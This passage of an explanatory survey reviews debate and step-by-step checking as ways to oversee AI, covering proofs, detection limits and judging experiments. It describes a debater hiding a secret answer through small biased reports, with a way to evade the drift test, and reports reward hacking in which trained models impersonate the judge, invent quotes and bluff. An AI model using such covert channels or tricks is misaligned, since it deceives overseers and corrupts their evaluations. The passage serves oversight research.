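The last column of the table assumes that every subclaim splits again in the same way and that Bob draws three times. In the first row, each run has about a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie. After about 190 runs, the chance of exposing it at least once reaches 95 per cent, since (63/64)¹⁹⁰ is about 0.05. People then judge about 190 final claims, while the full tree has 99³, or 970,299.

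No rule for combining 99 subclaims is more sensitive than the weakest-link rule in the third row. Under this rule, reaching 95 per cent with random draws would take about 2.9 million runs, three times as many as checking each final claim once, because random draws often repeat claims. Ought's trees all used this rule, and so does any argument in which every step is necessary. In the drug trial, the root claim needs all three subclaims, so its sensitivity is three.

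Barnes and Christiano had seen that random checks require robustness, and Li and colleagues give an exact measure of it. Their protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question and not just on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they ran no training experiments.

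### Why a lie survives each level with limited luck

The proof follows a wrong answer down the tree. Suppose Alice has answered the root claim wrongly. The rule produced that wrong answer from her answers about the subclaims, and it would have produced the correct one if those had all been correct. So at least one of her answers about the subclaims must be wrong.

Those wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1, by the definition of the weights. The total over all subclaims is at most ρ, or Alice would already have lost. Bob therefore draws one of the wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice is then defending a wrong answer one level lower, and the same reasoning applies. After *d* levels, the judge sees a false final claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. For a sensitivity of ρ = 4 and *d* = 3 levels, this bound is 1 in 64.

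An honest Alice never loses if she can answer every question in her tree and keeps the sensitivity of each split within the limit. A single loss therefore proves that she broke a rule or gave a wrong answer.

### No protocol can look in fewer places

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol could do much better. The number of human judgements needed still grows in proportion to ρ^*d* even when an honest Bob helps the judge, both can see the whole tree and talk to Alice as much as they like, and they can choose each new question after hearing the last answer.

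The case of 99 papers that must all support the assumption shows why. Suppose Bob and the judge examine ten papers. The chance that they examine a given paper is on average at most 10 in 99, so at least one paper has a chance no higher than that. If that paper alone didn't support the assumption, the conclusion would be false. But unless Bob and the judge examined that paper, they would see the same things as when all 99 support the assumption, so they couldn't tell the two situations apart.

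For other rules, Li and colleagues show that there is always a set of final claims that would overturn the root claim and that the judge and Bob are unlikely to examine. If they make *m* queries, their chance of examining any claim in the set is at most *m*/ρ^*d*. To be right 95 per cent of the time whether the root claim is true or false, they need at least 0.9ρ^*d* queries. For a sensitivity of four and three levels, that is 58 queries, compared with about 190 runs of the protocol, so the protocol is within a small factor of the best possible.

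This limit counts both real human judgements and Bob's predictions of them. With the doubly-efficient protocol, a person could judge just one of the 970,299 final claims, but Bob would first have to go through all of them. Debate can move this work from people to Bob, but the total number of places to examine stays high.

The limit also depends on treating human judgement as a black box. The judge or a debater can submit a question and receive an answer, but can't use how a person arrived at it. Theorists can do much better when they know the program behind a computation. The PCP theorem shows how to rewrite a proof so that each error is, in effect, spread over many places, and someone who reads just three random bits has a real chance of noticing one. As *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* explains, such results fail when a computation depends on a black box, which is why its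 protocol needs two competing debaters.

Nobody has the program for human judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that theorists could adapt those methods to it. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi do without a second debater by making stronger assumptions. One of their results requires a computation whose answer stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. According to Li and colleagues, this is a special case of low sensitivity for a single split. Another result requires the judgements to follow a simple algebraic formula, and there is no obvious reason why people's opinions on whether a study is flawed would do so.

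### When verdicts on single claims are wrong

The proofs depend heavily on a reliable judge, because the sampling protocol treats one lost run as proof that Alice's answer is wrong. The weakest-link problem therefore applies to runs as well as steps. If people wrongly rejected one true final claim in 100, an honest Alice would have only a 15 per cent chance of never losing over 190 runs (0.99¹⁹⁰).

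Suppose a designer counts the lost runs instead of acting on the first one. If people misjudge 10 per cent of final claims, an honest Alice loses 10 per cent of her runs, and a liar whom Bob catches as rarely as the theorem allows loses about 11 per cent. The designer would need thousands of runs to tell them apart and would have to know the judges' error rate almost exactly.

The noisy version of doubly-efficient debate handles disagreement better, since Alice only has to predict how people will split. It may still work when judges disagree as widely as Ought's did. It has more trouble with an error that most people share. If nine judges in ten would accept the mortality subclaim because the quote from the diabetes passage seems to support it, the correct prediction is 90 per cent, and Bob loses if he disputes it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether debate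 can work when the judge is wrong about a particular set of questions.

Li and colleagues also assume that people can easily verify whether correct answers to the subclaims would settle the claim. Ought's judges failed at this with the claim about the banned Chinese film. Checking a random subclaim would have found nothing wrong, because the flaw was in the inference from the subclaims to the claim. In the example of the 99 papers, the rule is the weak point, because a majority of published papers can be wrong about a modelling assumption for reasons that checking any one paper would not reveal.

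The newer protocols may also not solve the obfuscation that Barnes and Christiano encountered in practice, because the physics arguments in their debates depended on every claim. Under the sampling protocol, Bob could object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice would lose. This blocks the obfuscated arguments, but also correct arguments of the same form. An honest Alice would have to find a more robust argument for the same answer, and nobody has shown that the physics questions have one.

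She must also be able to answer every subquestion in her tree. The protocols therefore don't help with answers that an expert trusts from long experience but can't break down into parts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could give mathematical subclaims as proofs that the program Lean can check, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It isn't known how many important questions can be split cleanly into these two kinds of claims.

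### What else debaters can tell the judge

Holland and colleagues use a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe to illustrate the freedom Alice has even when the verdict is correct. She can prove the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked her to assess. The verdict on the bridge would be correct whether or not the hint is true.

They measure this freedom in the noisy version of doubly-efficient debate. Alice has to report a probability at every step, but the judge tolerates small errors. To convey a hidden yes or no, she can raise every report slightly for yes or lower every report slightly for no. Each change is too small for Bob to challenge successfully, and her chance of winning hardly changes. But the reports influence how the record continues at each step, so over many steps the record reveals her hidden answer.

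The information Alice conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the change and *T* is the number of steps, until the record has revealed a large part of the answer. With *K* = 1, the guarantee that she can still win covers changes of up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²*T* reaches 1 after 5.76 million steps, so the channel is very slow under the proof's strict tolerance. A practical debate with a looser tolerance would give her more room to convey information, as would one in ordinary language, where she chooses words and examples as well as numbers.

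Holland and colleagues measure what someone could work out from the record, not what a judge would notice or believe. Their result shows that a rule about accuracy doesn't close the channel, but not that debaters could use the channel to manipulate people.

As a partial remedy, they let Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent errors as well as a single report. Random errors mostly cancel out over a window of many steps, while changes in the same direction don't. A window of 256 steps is long enough to detect changes of 1/2,400. In their analysis, a debater who keeps making changes of a detectable size wins at most one time in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least three times in five. The judge has to do more work to check a longer window. The test also detects only a steady drift, so Alice could evade it by alternately raising and lowering her reports so that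 the changes average out to zero.

### Accepting a claim only on passed checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* removes the opponent and lets a person question a single AI model, as in consultancy. But the person accepts the model's answer only after enough checks have passed, however convincing the model's explanations are. A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known minimum chance of failing it, whatever the model replies. The person can ask other questions, but the answers don't count as evidence.

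The main example is a conference schedule that the model claims has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. She then draws requirements at random and compares the times with the original records. If the list has 50 requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each draw has at least a 1 in 50 chance of exposing it.

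The protocol keeps a running score that starts at 1. A false claim passes each check with probability at most 49/50, so each passed check multiplies the score by the inverse, 50/49. One failed check rejects the claim. If the organiser accepts only when the score reaches 20, the chance that she ever accepts a false claim is at most 1 in 20. This holds even if the model adapts its answers to her questions.

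Unlike the debate proofs, this one allows for a person who makes mistakes. If she does a check correctly with probability at least *c*, the highest chance that a false claim passes rises from *q* to 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), so each passed check adds less to the score. Her mistakes can also make a true claim fail. With 50 requirements, she needs about 150 passed checks. If she gets one check in 100 wrong and the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is 22 per cent (0.99¹⁵⁰).

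The schedule is another case in which every requirement must hold, so random draws are a poor choice. She could check all 50 requirements once with a third of the effort. Random checking is more useful where a short test can expose an error anywhere in a long calculation. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, she can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, however large the tables are, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests. Such tests need a task with a known mathematical structure, which most research papers and legal contracts lack.

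The paper's experiments used a second model as the checker, with no human participants, on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of very hard exam questions. The answers the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. The 1 in 20 guarantee does not apply to questions like these, because nobody has a test that is known to catch wrong answers to them at a fixed rate.

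## Experiments in which the judge reads the whole debate

The proofs require a judge who rarely makes mistakes. Since 2022, researchers have tested how well people and models judge whole debates, usually by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues unopposed. In many of these studies, the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. If judges do better with a debate than with a consultant, the opponent has probably helped them. But judges can do worse with a consultant than with no argument at all, so some studies also test judges who see only the question or only the proposed answer.

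### Stories that the judge cannot read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them short stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave people a written argument for the correct answer and another for an incorrect one. A follow-up that year added a round of counter-arguments. The judges had too little time to read the text properly. In both studies, the arguments did not make them more accurate. Excerpts that another person had picked from the text did help, so the judges could use evidence.

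In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues then found that debate helped. People again served as both debaters and judges, but the debaters were more skilled and the debates ran for several rounds. The judge could question the debaters between rounds and decided when to stop. The judge could see only short quotes from the text, which the debaters chose. Judges picked the correct answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Because so much changed between the two sets of experiments, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from longer debates, the judges' questions or better debaters. Judges also had more to gain from debate because the text was hidden from them. Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

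Around the same time, Anthropic (2023) chose to have its judge evaluate each debate as one continuous transcript, rather than dividing the debate into a tree or asking the judge to focus on one crucial point. Anthropic expected this to make the process less brittle, but also expected that some questions would take an extreme amount of resources to resolve and that others would perhaps be impossible.

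Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judge still could not read the text. Model judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without help, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each statement and keeping the one that a judge model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, as the original proposal predicts if persuasion helps the honest side more.

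Consultancy was a weak comparison in some of this work. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in an earlier study believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. If half the consultants argue for a wrong answer, such a judge can be right at most 60 per cent of the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a judge whose stated probabilities matched how often it was right. They also trained a debater model on debates between copies of itself, so that it learned to prefer winning arguments to losing ones. The judge's accuracy rose as the debaters got better at winning, but it did not rise when consultants were trained to persuade the same kind of judge.

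A judge in these experiments reads the whole debate but only fragments of the text, so he shares some of the limits of Ought's judges, who saw genuine quotes from film reviews they had not read. Software can confirm that a quoted line appears in a story, but not whether the line is a fact, a joke or a lie that a character later admits to. Unlike Ought's second expert, an opponent in a debate can explain in his own words why a quote is misleading. But if the opponent overlooks the character's admission, the judge has no way to find it.

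Hiding the text from the judge also makes it harder to tell what debate contributes. Some of the gain may come from debaters fetching evidence, which a search tool could also do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage.

### When the judge can see the problem and the answer

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker models judging stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the experimenters assigned the consultant a side at random. Random assignment forces some consultants to defend answers they would not have given, which makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. Debate also beat having the judge answer the question alone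 when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when there was no hidden text.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removes that handicap. A model called the proposer writes a program or solves a logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the answer and why. Both then speak in two further rounds, and a weaker model, which sees the problem and the answer, judges whether the answer is correct. Only the tests for the programs and the official solutions to the puzzles are hidden from the judge, and the experimenters use these to score its verdicts.

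The same researchers, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June 2026. The table below gives their macro-F1 scores for four versions of what the judge reads. Macro-F1 rewards a judge for recognising both correct and incorrect answers. If 61 per cent of the answers are correct, a judge who accepts them all is right 61 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

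| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Answer and its defence (consultancy) | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
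| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate clearly beats consultancy in five of the eight rows, but one of the five, the gpt-oss models on maths, is misleading. Debate scores 0.746 there and consultancy 0.682, but the judge does just as well with the answer alone (0.750). In all three maths rows, the judge did worse after reading the proposer's defence because it accepted more wrong answers. Compared with the answer alone, the critic's opening helps by 7 to 19 points in four rows and makes little difference in the other four.

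### How much the later speeches add

The last two columns of the table differ only in whether the judge reads the speeches after the critic's opening. Full debate scores higher in four rows and lower in four. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, three pairs of models benefited from debate on code and logic, and almost all of that benefit came from one answer and one critique. For these pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

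The later speeches sometimes made a verdict worse. In some cases on the code tasks, the proposer and critic were both right and the judge agreed with them after the opening, but it changed its verdict after reading the full debate. It tended to invent its own counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and use them to overrule both debaters. This may be partly because the judge was instructed to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself.

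Later speeches might still be useful in other kinds of debate. In these experiments the critic could agree with the proposer, and when it did, the later rounds had no disagreement to resolve. The debaters also had not been trained to use rebuttals well. A commenter on the post who had worked on earlier, adversarial experiments called the format a "scaffolded grader" and argued that research on oversight should test opponents who are trying to win. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version is not adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both kinds of debate.

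The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, because it rewards judges who accept and reject in balanced proportions. In reply, Elasky and colleagues published the differences in plain accuracy. Debate still beat consultancy by about 11 points on both logic pairs and by 8 on code with the larger Qwen models. On maths with those models, the gain shrank to 2.5 points.

### Whether the judge checks what the critic says

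One of the code examples shows how a critique can help. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of nodes, with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*. But the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, since the whole tree counts as a subtree of size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes has a subtree of size at least 1. Elasky and colleagues report that, without a critique, the judge tried the sample inputs and a trivial case, then accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

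In another example, the critic correctly pointed out that the proposer's program failed for an input of zero. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, although the transcript contained everything needed to catch the mistake. The judge had written out a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero, but the program had no such rule and printed 4.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The three pairs that improved on code and logic met both conditions, and the two that did not improve met neither. With gpt-oss on code, for example, reviewers found independent checking in 82 per cent of the judge's correct verdicts on consultancies but only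 31 per cent of those on full debates. That judge seems to have relied on the opponent's testimony instead of doing its own checking. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because every pair met either both conditions or neither, the experiment cannot show whether both are necessary.

The three successful judges appeared to check nearly everything, with rates between 91 and 100 per cent when a critic was present, but the reviewers calculated these rates from correct verdicts only. In the June post, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because the questions the critic gets wrong are also harder for the judge. Elasky and colleagues still conclude that the judge was probably often just rubber-stamping the critic's opinion.

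The critic helps a stronger judge less. When the researchers replaced the 35B judge on the code tasks with a 122B model, the judge's score on the answer alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while its score with the critic's opening stayed at 0.85. The advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3. Giving the 35B judge simpler instructions also halved the advantage, to 7 points, by improving its consultancy verdicts. A large gain over consultancy can therefore mean either that the debate was useful or that the judge was unusually bad without it.

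The accuracy figures also depend on the labels. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate seemed to triple the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers, from 30 to 90 per cent. The researchers traced this to mistakes in the tasks. One description asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January, including both dates, but the test expected nine entries. Both debaters correctly produced ten, the judge agreed, and the scoring counted this as an error. On maths problems, a label for the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was checked. In one debate the critic accepted the crucial step of a proof without checking it, but the final answer happened to be right, so the judge got credit for accepting it.

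### People and models who already have an opinion

The judges in these code and logic experiments were all models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on the same material. The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well. One was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters had no source text hidden from the judges. Each person chose an answer, read one debate and chose again.

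The study's five experiments had 507 human participants in total. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Among people who read a debate and then judged the same claim alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, although the judges became more confident.

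This is decent evidence that the debates changed some wrong opinions, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group began ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The reported percentages are consistent with 92 judges of debates and 80 of consultancies. With groups that small, a final difference of nine points could easily be chance. Even the 57.6 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 47 to 68, which includes the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Judges who said they were at least 75 per cent confident after reading were right more often, 74 per cent of the time, though that figure also includes people from the group discussions.

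Unprompted models began with much more knowledge of the topics. The table shows how their accuracy changed when they read the same debates.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

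Among the models, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. The study's title accurately describes how much the judges improved, but most of the models still scored well above the people. A judge who already knows the answer can gain little from a debate, and a persuasive debater can talk the judge into the wrong answer. The small Gemma model's accuracy fell from well above chance to about chance.

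To study prior opinions more directly, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic. Debate mostly strengthened the belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given, because this judge could always find arguments for its own side. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent when the belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false. Consultancy weakened the belief, with accuracy falling from 92 to 75 per cent when it was true and rising from 11 to 21 per cent when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more open to correction, and its accuracy rose from 4 to 20 per cent when it started with a false belief. The instruction to hold a belief may have discouraged the models from changing their minds, so these figures may overstate how strongly models resist changing their own opinions.

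In an earlier study, Carro's group had found that a judge can favour whoever speaks second. In the new experiment, the debaters therefore wrote each round at the same time, without seeing each other's latest statement, and the researchers produced every debate in both orders. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also had the debaters write at the same time, but its judges always read the critic second. Any preference for the second speaker would have made them more likely to adopt the critic's verdict, whether or not it was right.

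Combining several judges helped people more than it helped models. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes among people who had read the same kind of debate, group accuracy rose from 43 to 63 per cent, or to 65 per cent when they weighted the votes by confidence. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a discussion that had to end in agreement lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. Voting with seven copies was not significantly better than voting with three, probably because copies of one model make many of the same mistakes.

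### Judges who can check a few facts

A judge who cannot read the source might do better if he could check some claims against it. A small experiment that its author posted on an AI safety forum in 2026 tested this. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had a page-long description of a fictional continent and debated questions about it, such as whether a blockade had strengthened one country's economy. The judge saw only the debate, but could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement, and that model answered yes, no or not addressed.

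| Questions allowed | Wrong verdicts, 70B judge | Wrong verdicts, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

A few checks made both judges worse. Most of the larger judge's new mistakes came after the checker answered "no" about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one case the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that it had paid and didn't mention a dispute. The checker answered no, and the judge then trusted the honest debater less. The smaller judge's mistakes usually came from checking a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, getting a yes, and treating it as support for the wrong answer.

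Both mistakes resemble those of a judge who sees only one step. This judge had the whole debate but still gave too much weight to the one thing it had verified. The experiment is limited, though. Each row for up to five questions covers 318 debates on only 106 questions, and the row for 20 questions covers 39 debates. The larger judge was also right 98 per cent of the time without any information about the countries, so the true answers may have sounded better.

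### When the debaters train against the judge

In all the 2026 experiments described so far, the debaters had no chance to learn what persuades a particular judge, as they would in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the comparison condition, ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model played Alice, who wrote a solution and whose reward depended on the judge's verdict. In the debate condition, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique and received a higher reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer. The judge read the question, the solution and the critique, but not the correct answer, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

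Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. Her reward kept rising while her answers got worse. She used an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments written as if by the judge or Bob. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

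With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The gain of 2.1 points is small, about 45 per cent of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is more useful. On a task without known answers, developers could not see when accuracy had started to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

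Debate worked in this experiment only after the researchers limited how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. The judge was treating length as a sign of quality. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes still dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that current debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them, but they acknowledge that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

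To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffing. He invented quotes from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and put his accusations in bold or capital letters. The judge could have checked the quotes against Alice's solution, but it often believed him. A rule allowing only real quotes, like the one in the QuALITY experiments, would have blocked the invented quotes but not the false claims that she had misread the problem.

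Alice did better against this Bob when she could reply. With the weakened judge, verdicts stayed more reliable in debates with a rebuttal than in debates without one, and both kinds of debate did better than training without Bob. Alice's rebuttals also used bold type, capitals and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics after reading both sides. With the normal judge, early runs showed no benefit from a rebuttal. This fits the finding that later speeches add little when the judge can check the critique, and suggests that they matter more when it can't.

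In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment also found that results depended on the task. It generated many solutions, critiques and rebuttals for each question and selected those that a weaker judge scored highest, instead of training the debaters. Selecting solutions by the judge's score sometimes lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic reduced this effect. Adding a rebuttal then raised accuracy on programming tasks and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. To test whether a longer debate helped merely because the models wrote more, the group let the proposer use the same amount of extra text for reasoning. This did worse than debate on programming and puzzles but better on proofs. The main results cover only 28 questions.

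Arcadia Alignment also noticed a drawback of showing the judge everything a critic writes. The critics could not reason in private, so they often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge had become suspicious and might not believe the critic about the real flaw. A judge who saw only the final objection would not have had this problem.

Other changes to what the judge reads did not stop reward hacking. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions side by side, Alice learned to exploit it even faster. When they had her write her solution in numbered steps of limited length, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. The same judge still read all the steps together, so this did not test factored evaluation. Debate does not always prevent hacking either. According to Kenton and colleagues, concurrent work by Wells and colleagues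 also found that accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with false objections. That experiment used easier maths problems, most of which the model could solve before training.

### No sign yet of obfuscated arguments

None of these 2026 studies reports an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can find the flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* does not study the problem because its format differs from the one in the theory. Its tasks would also rarely produce such an argument, since one failing input is enough to refute a program. Carro and colleagues used factual questions that don't need long chains of reasoning.

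Training on maths problems gave Alice a better opportunity to hide a mistake, because she could have earned a reward for a long solution with one flaw in it. Kenton and colleagues instead saw shortcuts, unjustified claims and impersonation, which are easier to learn. Their review of the solutions was partly automated, and they say they do not fully understand which tricks debate prevents. A well-hidden flaw might have escaped both Bob and the reviewers, though comparison with the correct answers would still have shown that the verdict was wrong.

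In a separate test, they did find that Bob, like the experts who worried Barnes and Christiano, could usually recognise a correct answer but struggled to convince the judge of it. They first trained him to say whether Alice's solution was correct, and he learned to do this accurately. They then rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

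## Experiments in which models check steps in isolation

In the debate experiments, the judge read one long exchange, and some models gave worse verdicts after reading more of it. Other researchers have shown a model only one step of an argument and the statements that step directly relies on (its premises), and asked the model whether the step follows. Most of this work is meant to catch mistakes in mathematics or factual text, but it also tests the central assumption of factored evaluation.

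### The same steps with more or less context

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 solve problems from six datasets and then check its own solutions. For each dataset, they used 50 solutions that human annotators considered valid and 50 that contained a mistake. When GPT-3.5 read a whole solution at once, it accepted 97 per cent of the valid solutions and 93 per cent of the flawed ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a solution was valid.

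They then had the model write solutions in a stricter format. It first numbers the facts in the question, and for each step it cites the numbers of the statements it uses. In one question, March had 0.81 inches of rain and April had 0.35 inches less, and the model had to find April's total. It correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but cited only the statement about the difference. A judge who sees only that statement and the step cannot tell where 0.81 comes from, so the step fails. Ling and colleagues accept a solution only if all its steps pass, which is the weakest-link rule.

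With this method, the judge's average accuracy rose from 52 to 69 per cent. But the solutions were also in a new format, so this comparison changes two things at once. A cleaner test kept the format and the step-by-step checking, and varied only what the judge saw and whether the prompt included a worked example of a check:

| What the judge sees with each step | Worked example | Valid solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Average |
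|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier statements | Yes | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| Only the cited premises | Yes | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| Only the cited premises | No | 75% | 31% | 53% |

Cutting the context improved the average by 12 points. The judge mainly became better at accepting valid solutions, and more than half of that gain came from a single dataset of questions about dates. The advantage disappeared without the worked example. On another task, joining the last letters of a list of words, the judge caught only about one in twenty flawed solutions, whether or not the context was cut. Ling and colleagues suspect that this is because each step depends on all the previous ones, so little context can be cut.

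They also took a majority vote among several checks of each step. On simple arithmetic problems, using ten votes instead of one raised the share of valid solutions accepted from 86 to 92 per cent, but raised the share of flawed solutions rejected only from 38 to 40 per cent. The votes all came from the same model, which presumably missed the same mistakes each time.

### A short chain of reasoning, step by step

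Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, made a similar comparison with newer models. The small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions to maths problems from four datasets. From each dataset, the researchers took 50 solutions with the right answer and 50 with a wrong one, and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into some of the correct solutions.

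In the full-context condition, the judge reads the question and every step up to the one it is judging. In the reduced condition, a model first picks out the premises of each step. The judge then reads only the step to check its calculation, and reads the step with its premises to check its logic. Finally, a program looks for steps that passed but rely on a step that failed.

An example that You, Xue and colleagues (2025) use in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* shows why the program is necessary. The problem states that *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, so *x* is 14. A model's solution goes wrong twice:

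| Step | Premise | Verdict of a judge who sees only this row |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 3/5 | The problem, which has 2/5 | Reject, because the fraction is different |
| 2. 5*x* = 9*x* − 20 | Step 1 | Reject, because 3 × 7 is 21 |
| 3. *x* = 5 | Step 2 | Accept, because 4*x* = 20 |

All three verdicts are right, since step 3 does follow from step 2, but *x* = 5 is still the wrong answer. The program therefore relabels step 3 as an accumulation error, meaning a valid step with a faulty premise.

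For solutions with wrong answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the judges labelled this share of steps correctly:

| Judge and context | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 96% | 48% | 13% |
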